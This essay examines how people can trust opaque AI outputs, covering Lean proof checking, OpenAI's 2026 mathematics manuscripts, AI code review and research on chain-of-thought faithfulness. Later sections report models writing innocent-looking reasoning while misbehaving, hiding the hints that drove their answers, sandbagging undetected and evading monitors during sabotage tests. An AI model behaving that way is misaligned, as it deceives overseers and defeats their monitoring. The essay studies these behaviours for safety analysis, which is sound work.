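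The check is easy because the network's answer includes the factors. If it said only "8051 is not prime", the user would have to look for factors herself or run some other test. It is often easy to check that something exists when given an example, and much harder to check that something holds in every case. A map coloured with four colours shows that four are enough for that map, but showing that four are enough for every map requires a proof, however many maps have been coloured.

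### Duede on discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with a claim by whatever means, from the *context of justification*, in which they assess the reasons for believing it. Hans Reichenbach named the two contexts in 1938. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity does not undermine a finding if scientists use the network only for discovery and justify the finding by other means.

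One of his cases concerns knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however anyone pulls the string about. Some of these are geometric and others algebraic, and researchers suspected a link between the two kinds but couldn't say what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from a knot's geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, when chance would have given 25%, so a link probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and three inputs stood out. The mathematicians used these to guess a formula, constructed knots that violated it, revised it, and proved the new version for every knot of a large class:

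$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma(K)$ is the signature of the knot $K$, and $\text{slope}(K)$ is a new quantity built from the three inputs. $\text{vol}(K)$ is the volume of the space around the knot, $\text{inj}(K)$ measures how narrow that space gets, and $c$ is a constant. The proof does not rely on the network, so a reader who suspects that the network picked up a quirk of its training examples can ignore the network and read the proof.

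His other case is about predicting where aftershocks will occur. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on AUC, not much better than chance, and a network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede says whether the revised theory is justified depends on its fit with established physics and its own predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a model with only two adjustable numbers, which casts doubt on how much the network had revealed about earthquakes. They could raise that doubt without knowing anything about the network's inner workings, as Duede's argument would suggest.

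He doesn't extend the argument to outputs that scientists treat as findings in their own right, such as a protein shape predicted by a network. He thinks that justifying such an output will usually require access to the network's logic. That seems too strict, since biologists can test a predicted shape by experiment just as they can test a theory of aftershocks. However, opacity may do some harm even in discovery. Because testing takes time and money, a laboratory that relies on a network for its ideas may never test good ones that the network ranks low.

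### How software checks a proof

Experts may need months to check a proof of several hundred pages, and they can still miss a mistake. A *proof assistant* such as Lean can do part of this checking. The claim that 8051 is not prime is a simple example of how this works.

1. *Informal claim.* Somebody writes in ordinary language that 8051 is not prime.
2. *Formal statement.* A person or an AI system translates this into the assistant's language, as "there are whole numbers $a$ and $b$, both greater than 1, such that $ab = 8051$".
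3. *Proof.* A person or an AI system supplies $a = 83$ and $b = 97$ together with the arithmetic. For a harder theorem this would be a long chain of steps, each using a definition, an axiom or an earlier result.
4. *Checking.* A small program called the *kernel* goes through the chain and tests whether each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules.

The software that searches for a proof can be huge, opaque and full of bugs, because a separate program, the kernel, checks whatever proof it produces. Only the kernel and the computer running it have to work correctly. Since the kernel is small, experts can read it, and other programmers can write their own version and see whether it agrees. Reviewers also have to look for gaps, because Lean lets authors skip a step with the keyword "sorry" and add their own axioms.

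But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal claim. If the translator forgets to say that $a$ and $b$ must be greater than 1, the kernel will accept $a = 1$ and $b = 8051$ as a valid proof, although every number, prime or not, can be factored this way. Lean's conventions can also mislead people, because a familiar formula may not have its usual meaning. For non-negative whole numbers, Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0, and it also defines $1/0$ as 0. A person who knows both the mathematics and the language therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

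### Tymoczko and Burge on the four-colour theorem

Philosophers argued about computer-checked mathematics long before AI systems wrote any. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem changes what mathematicians mean by "proof". A traditional proof lets readers see for themselves that every step follows, but part of the evidence for this theorem was the result of a computer run, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. If he is right, our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

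The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He holds that people are entitled to accept what somebody presents as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. A mathematician who relies on a colleague's theorem has to hear or read the words, but on Burge's view her senses only give her access to the message and aren't part of her justification. He extends this to computers, so a belief based on a computer's result can still count as *a priori*, meaning its justification doesn't rest on experience.

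Tymoczko and Burge disagree more about what kind of justification people have than about whether they have any. The most important part of Burge's view for AI-written mathematics is the condition about reasons for doubt. Someone who knows that a system sometimes writes convincing but incorrect proofs has such a reason whenever she reads one of its proofs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four-colour proof that the proof assistant Coq could check from beginning to end. It was no easier for a human to survey, so Tymoczko's point still holds. However, people now have to trust a small kernel that many mathematicians use for other things, rather than programs that Appel and Haken wrote for this one theorem.

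### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Proofs written in ordinary language are hard to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at the ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

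The release of 6 October 2026 was far larger, with 722 manuscripts that OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair the proofs.

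About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the papers to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

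The number of failed attempts matters when screening can let wrong solutions through. Suppose the model had attempted 4,000 problems and solved 300, and OpenAI's own screening had mistakenly passed one in twenty of the other 3,700 attempts. OpenAI would then have published 185 wrong solutions along with the 300 right ones, so more than a third of the published solutions would be wrong. If the kernel has accepted a proof, the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether that proof is valid.

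Outsiders have confirmed only some of the results. Engadget described the release as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed the findings. The second account fits better with the group's own statement, quoted in ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, that the release is the beginning of a process of human understanding, not its completion. Epoch AI counts some of the proofs as solutions in its Erdős benchmark. On 29 November, several weeks after the release, Infobae was still reporting Sutherland's expectation that most would hold up, which is an expert's informed guess rather than the result of a review.

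Some papers are hard to review. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If that paper has a Lean version, he may be justified in believing the theorem without being able to learn anything from the proof.

### A Lean proof that differs from the written proof

A month earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, finding the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. The company published a paper and a Lean version together, and a reader would naturally assume that the Lean version verifies the paper.

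A valid Lean proof does not show that the informal argument it was meant to formalise is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. The claim is that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$, and a bad proof of it factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the bad proof in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

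Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using the first $m+4$ derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result uses $m+5$, which makes it weaker because it assumes more. At another point the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They explain that such mismatches are expected if an AI system keeps rewriting a proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the final version proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether it follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

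They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate, because Lean hasn't checked that estimate.

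In his blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit asks whether anybody can trust the Lean versions of the hundreds of October results, given what happened with Navier–Stokes. This worry conflates the papers with the formal theorems. The mismatch is a reason to doubt that Lean has verified what the papers contain, but it is not by itself a reason to doubt the theorems that the kernel accepted, as long as somebody has read their formal statements. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer program can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent a competent person from checking that a particular statement was translated faithfully.

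On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI has shown it only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, no one else can check the proof.

### Laboratory tests and software tests

Outside mathematics, checking a conclusion usually requires an experiment, and experiments can go wrong in ways that a proof assistant's kernel can't. To test a protein shape predicted by a neural network, biologists can fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and compare the resulting pattern with the one the predicted shape would produce. The network makes its prediction in minutes or hours, but growing a crystal can take months, and some proteins never form one.

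The test can also depend on the prediction it is supposed to check. The detector records how bright each spot in the pattern is but not the phase of the waves, and researchers need both to compute an image of the molecule. They often estimate the missing phases from a predicted shape, and the image then tends to look like the prediction even where the prediction is wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2023 study by comparing predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, with images made without using those predictions. Many parts matched very closely, but some predictions that AlphaFold had rated very reliable were wrong, either in the details or in how large parts of the protein fit together.

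Doboszewski and Elder's main condition for trusting opaque methods in astronomy is an independent check on the results. The radio telescopes that image black holes sample only part of the incoming signal, so very different images fit the same data. Astronomers are considering neural networks for this work because they collect data faster than they can analyse it. They published the first image, from 2017 observations, in 2019, but took until 2024 to publish one from 2018 observations. Doboszewski and Elder would trust a network here only if other methods provided an independent check, and they say there would then be little need to make the network explainable. They are more worried about the simulations of hot gas that the networks may depend on. If a simulation is wrong, the results of a network that learned from it will probably match it anyway, so the match would not show that either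 is correct.

Programmers check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. A computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Tests can also reject code that works. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems 500 real problems from software projects and uses tests to judge their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

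That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but the 59.4% rate can't be assumed to hold for them because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models found difficult. A test might, for example, require a function name that the problem never mentions, so a model that fails may still have written good code. A model that passes may have guessed well or seen the published solution in its training data, as OpenAI found that leading models had for some of the problems. Interpreting a failed test, like interpreting a flagged scan, therefore requires considering how often the test itself is wrong.

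### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

Besides running tests, programmers at many companies have a colleague read each proposed change, known as a *pull request*, before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted AI to double the number of changes per engineer. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target ten months after announcing it, with 2.09 times as many changes per engineer as before. AI may not have caused the whole increase. The study's main estimate, which allows for company-wide trends, is about a 1.46-fold increase for a developer using AI as heavily as people did by the end of the study.

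The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company no longer had people do all of the reviewing.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, even though the percentage fell. The number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

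This had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were not especially common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects and don't account for code that will be hard to maintain. If fewer people read the code, they may also take longer to notice its problems.

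According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some programmers regard human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, while others want humans to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review the code. Unlike Lean's kernel, which applies fixed rules that people can inspect, an AI reviewer is another opaque system and may well have the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code, so its approval should be trusted only as far as its track record supports.

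Mathematicians face a similar imbalance. If an expert needed a month to referee each of the 722 manuscripts, refereeing them all would take 60 years of work. Humphreys worried about computations with too many steps for a person to follow, but here a person may be able to read each step, and there are too many papers to check.

### Cheap checks, costly checks and no check

How much opacity matters for a conclusion depends a good deal on what it would cost to check the conclusion directly.

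| Check | Examples | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | The factors of 8051; a Lean proof of a short statement that an expert has read | The statement may not mean what people intended |
| Costly | A proof in ordinary language; a predicted protein shape; a flagged scan; a large code change | Reviewers make mistakes or run out of time, and an experiment may not be independent |
| None | A refused loan; a forecast for the distant future that people must act on now | Nobody finds out in time whether the conclusion was right |

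A conclusion can move from one row to another. For example, formalising a proof takes a lot of work once, but afterwards anyone can check it easily. When every check takes a lot of work, people can carefully check a random sample and learn roughly how many of the rest are wrong, though not which ones. Random sampling would suit OpenAI's unformalised papers better than letting mathematicians pick the ones that interest them, because errors found in papers picked that way would be little evidence about the rest.

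A bank could test its model's loan refusals by lending to a small random selection of the applicants the model would turn down and seeing how many repay. This would cost money and leave some of those borrowers with debts they couldn't pay. The bank would learn how often the model is wrong about such applicants, but not whether it was wrong about any particular applicant who was still refused.

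## Whether a model's stated reasons justify its answer

When an answer is too expensive or slow to check directly, a reader may still be able to check the reasons given for it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model recommends refusing a loan because the applicant missed four payments last year, the loan officer can check the payment record.

A model's chain of thought is often not a record of how it reached its answer, but some research treats it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. GPT-4o classified 21.7% of them as having methods or safety claims that depend on the text being such a record. That figure may be too high, though even half of it would be worrying. A person who classified 100 of the papers disagreed with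 GPT-4o about ten that it had put in this group, and a random 100 should contain only about 22 papers from the group.

### How a model writes its reasons

Each word-piece in a chain of thought depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Suppose somebody asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model may write that it needs the third side, then that $5^2 + 12^2 = 169$, then that the third side is 13 cm, and finally that the perimeter is 30 cm. By the last line, the 13 is already in the text, and the model can use it just as it uses the numbers in the question.

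So written steps can help in the way that scratch paper helps a person. But the network doesn't have to use them. It computes the probability of each possible answer $a$ from the question $q$ and the chain $c$ together:

$$P(a \mid q, c)$$

Because $q$ is still there, the network can get from the question to the answer directly, which *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a shortcut. If changing $c$ makes no difference to this probability, the chain did not affect the answer, however sensible it looks. The paper calls a chain *sufficient* if it determines the answer and *necessary* if altering it changes the answer. A chain can lead every reader to the model's answer even though the model would have given that answer without it.

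One reason for the gap is that a network does a great many things at once, while a text has to put one thing after another. When a model works out $\sqrt{144}$, it may be recalling a memorised fact, calculating, and matching the question to similar ones, all in parallel. The chain will describe one of these at most. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain, the model still answered 12. (Models have also described the school method of addition when their internal computation partly worked in another way.)

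Training doesn't necessarily make a model's stated reasons match its computation. If developers reward only correct final answers, the reward doesn't depend on whether the text describes the computation. Rewarding the text for looking innocent can make matters worse. Barez and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Bowen Baker and others made a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought part of the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking chains while still misbehaving.

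Some researchers suspect that the content of the chain hardly matters, and that writing it helps only by giving the model more computation. Some evidence supports this, since specially trained models can solve more problems after writing a row of meaningless dots. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the chains of ordinary models and concluded that extra computation alone did not seem to explain the improvement. They also found that models relied heavily on the chain in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

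An explanation that a user asks for *after* the answer can't have caused it, because the explanation didn't exist yet. It could still accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

### Sound arguments and actual causes

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the answer. For Barez and colleagues, it must identify all the causally important factors and how they relate, but it needn't list every multiplication. They include soundness among their requirements but admit that it isn't strictly necessary, because if a model reasons badly, a faithful chain will record the bad reasoning. It seems clearer to ask separately whether the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support the conclusion, and whether it caused the answer.

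They imagine adding a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", to the triangle question. A model may copy the hint into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from. Anyone who checks the addition will find the mistake.

Now suppose the hint had said 30. The model might copy that too, and every line of its chain would be correct. A reader who checked each line would be justified in believing that the perimeter is 30 cm, even though the hint had caused the answer. But she would be wrong to conclude that the model can be trusted to add three numbers, because it may copy a false hint next time.

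| | The argument produced the answer | Something else produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | A reader who checks it can believe the answer and has some idea how the model will treat similar cases | A reader who checks it can believe the answer but may be wrong about when the model will fail |
| Unsound argument | The reader has found a mistake that the model may make again | The answer may be right, but the text gives no reason to believe it |

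The bottom right-hand case does occur. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that calculates a triangle's third side as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". The 13 gives the correct total, but it didn't come from the written calculation.

This defence of unfaithful arguments depends on the reader checking them properly, and outside mathematics she can rarely check every step. Suppose a model gets 80% of a certain kind of question right, and its arguments convince her in 95% of those cases. If the model is also good at defending wrong answers, its arguments might convince her in 60% of the remaining cases. Then

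$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86$$

Reading a convincing argument has raised her confidence only from 80% to 86%. If she checked so carefully that just 2% of the arguments for wrong answers got past her, the figure would be over 99%. So the value of the argument depends on how often an argument for a wrong answer would have passed the same check. A model that settles on an answer and then writes a case for it is likely to produce arguments of just this kind. Unfaithfulness is therefore harmless only if the reader's checks are strict. (How far displayed reasoning persuades readers in practice is a matter for experiments on users.)

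### The hint experiment

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its chain of thought, so researchers plant a reason themselves.

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to another option, say C. The hint may be a remark that a professor favours C, or a line of data that looks like an answer key.
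3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C, because there the hint probably made the difference.
4. They read the chains in those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint}}{\text{answers that changed to the hinted option}}$$

If 200 out of 1,000 answers change to the hinted option, and the chains of thought for 150 of them mention the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 75%. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. If 20 of the 200 would have switched to that option anyway, their chains had no influence from the hint to mention. Excluding them, the rate is 150 out of 180, or 83%.

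A chain could also mention the professor's opinion and then reach C independently, so a mention doesn't prove reliance. The hint may instead prompt the model to reconsider C, and the chain may then record a real argument that changed the answer. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even a perfect score would show only that chains disclose planted hints, not that they disclose everything else that matters.

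The experiment grew out of *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models then tended to choose the answer in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains of thought (CoT) never mentioned the pattern and gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the questions differed in a feature that affected the answers but appeared in none of the chains, so the chains can't be the whole explanation.

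Those models didn't have the long training in reasoning that later ones received. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of the later models, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did.

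### Different rates for the same model

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged depending on the hint. The overall rate of acknowledgment was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

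These figures look much better than those of Chen and colleagues, but the studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in a third by James Chua and Owain Evans. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his version of the model may have been newer, and his judge accepted more things as an acknowledgement.

The method of judging alone can change the measured faithfulness rate a lot. When Young also classified the chains by searching for key phrases and giving the unclear cases to a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. It would be unwise to quote any of these percentages as *the* faithfulness of a model.

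Comparisons within a single study are safer. In Young's study, the chains of thought acknowledged hints about cheating, such as a leaked answer key, in 79.4% of cases. They acknowledged a professor's opinion in only 53.9% of cases, and in 35.5% they acknowledged a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for ordinary users, who seldom supply leaked answer keys but very often tell a model what they or someone else already thinks. A user who mentions her own diagnosis may get back an argument for it that reads like an independent opinion.

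Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers that found an even bigger difference. On 445 logic puzzles, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Failing to mention a helpful hint doesn't make the answer worse, but it leads the reader to overestimate how well the model would do without help.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

All the hints so far were easy to use. A model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the chain of thought. METR asked whether this would change if the model had to work to understand the hint.

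*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that were too hard for the models and had whole-number answers, which made a lucky guess very unlikely. METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One, in a program's change log, gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In only three did that reasoning plausibly omit both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

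That result is impressive, but it depends on what "show the main steps" means. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model writes that the numbers came to it in a dream, and then does the multiplication and the addition, METR counts the chain as faithful in a "relaxed" sense. By the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its chain, the models were not reliably faithful even on complicated clues. The relaxed sense may be enough for somebody looking for signs of misbehaviour. It is less useful to a reader deciding whether to believe the answer, because she needs to know where the premises came from, and a chain can meet the relaxed standard while giving an invented source for them.

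METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the chains, without seeing the clues, and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. So a chain can be good evidence about what a model did even if it isn't an honest account. But if only one attempt in a hundred used a clue, about 21% of the flags would be right, because false alarms would outnumber correct flags.

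Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested directly whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly in several steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the final answer was then wrong, the written step had probably affected it. Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

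The errors were altered numbers in the mathematics and misleading statements elsewhere, so the kind of error could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also tried altered numbers on harder arithmetic, and the rate there was 64.5%, so the difference seems to come from difficulty.

I don't think the 3.9% proves that models don't use the chain on easy questions. A model that notices an error in its text and corrects it has used the text, but Jia and Mu's headline rate doesn't count such cases. Their models were also small, with seven to nine billion weights. Still, the general pattern fits METR's, and it is what we would expect if models use written steps when they need them.

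A model's written reasoning is more likely to be part of the process that produced its answer when the question is hard. Unfortunately, the reader may then be unable to tell whether the reasoning is sound, and the model is more likely to follow its own mistakes to a wrong conclusion. On an easy question, she can check the argument herself, so it matters little whether it caused the answer.

Whether a task counts as hard also depends on the model. As models improve, they may not need to spell out reasoning that earlier models had to write down, and METR's reassuring result would then cover fewer tasks.

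### Whether explanations help predict the next answer

If unfaithful reasons mislead people about when a model will fail, faithful ones should help people predict what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, who differs in one or two respects. It makes the prediction once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

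$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the gain is $0.07/0.25$, or 28%. The 18 models in the study had gains between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide, but most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

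Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, as highly misleading, meaning that all five of the models predicting the next answer got it wrong after reading the explanation. The rate for the most capable models was about 7%.

In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Many philosophers would accept this argument. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. A reader could not have discovered from the stated principle that the sex of the pedestrians mattered.

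### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Users often can't read a model's chain of thought, though the discussion so far has assumed that somebody can. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the full chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Other providers have since done much the same. They have commercial reasons for this, because competitors can train their own models on the full text.

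A summary adds another place where information can get lost. If 75% of chains of thought include an acknowledgement of a hint and the summary preserves it in 80% of those cases, the user will see it only 60% of the time. A summary also makes it harder to check whether an argument is sound, which doesn't depend on faithfulness, because it may leave out the faulty step or make a muddled argument look tidy.

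Young's figures give some idea of how much of the reasoning can be missing from what the user sees, although they concern final answers rather than summaries. He searched the reasoning chains and the visible answers for words connected with the hints. About 87.5% of the chains contained such words, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

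Young writes that models "systematically suppress" acknowledgement of a hint, which may be too strong. He had told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, not only the hint's influence. Either way, the user can't tell from a brief answer that a hint influenced it.

Developers can still read the full chain, and they use it to watch for misbehaviour. They call a model *monitorable* to the extent that this works. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests Astra deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage the testers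 had asked for.

OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This would fit METR's finding. But the system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its chain of thought.

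Changes in a model's design could also make its reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" network, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and so can compute more before it writes the next word. The experts who talked to Fortune mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until the reasoning steps were completely opaque to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping chains of thought readable.

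If a reader only wants to know whether an answer is right, how much it matters that the model has become harder to monitor depends on how she uses the text. A proof is just as strong when the model that wrote it is harder to monitor. But if she reads the chain to find out whether the model consulted the patient's records or guessed, she needs information that Astra's chain is less likely to contain.

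### Human self-report

People's explanations of their own choices are often wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Turpin and colleagues later found a very similar pattern in language models.

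In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes, by sleight of hand, the experimenter gave them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, many readily explained the choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen lacked.

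Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such situations guess the causes of their behaviour from common beliefs about what influences choices, rather than observing them. Outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to make the same guesses. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison for models and found instead that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. However, a model's explanations and its later answers might simply reflect the same habits, much as a cautious person gives cautious reasons and acts cautiously without any self-observation.

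Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud while solving a problem can report fairly accurately what they are attending to, but that explanations they give afterwards are less reliable. METR found a similar difference between reasoning that a model needs for a task and remarks about influences that could affect it without any written reasoning.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons why it is fair to demand faithfulness from a machine, even though we accept explanations from people in spite of all this. First, in important matters we can test what people say against documents and other evidence, while developers often use chains of thought without any such test. Second, training can separate a model's real thoughts from what it says, and people don't normally undergo training that does this. Third, we are free to inspect a model's internal computation, but not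 to inspect people's brains at will.

The reply about training is the weakest, because people also learn to give reasons that others will accept, children from an early age and politicians through long practice. The point about inspection is stronger in principle, but it is only as good as the available methods. The point about evidence seems right to me, but it suggests holding people and models to the same standard, rather than holding models to a higher one, and believing neither merely because the explanation sounds good.

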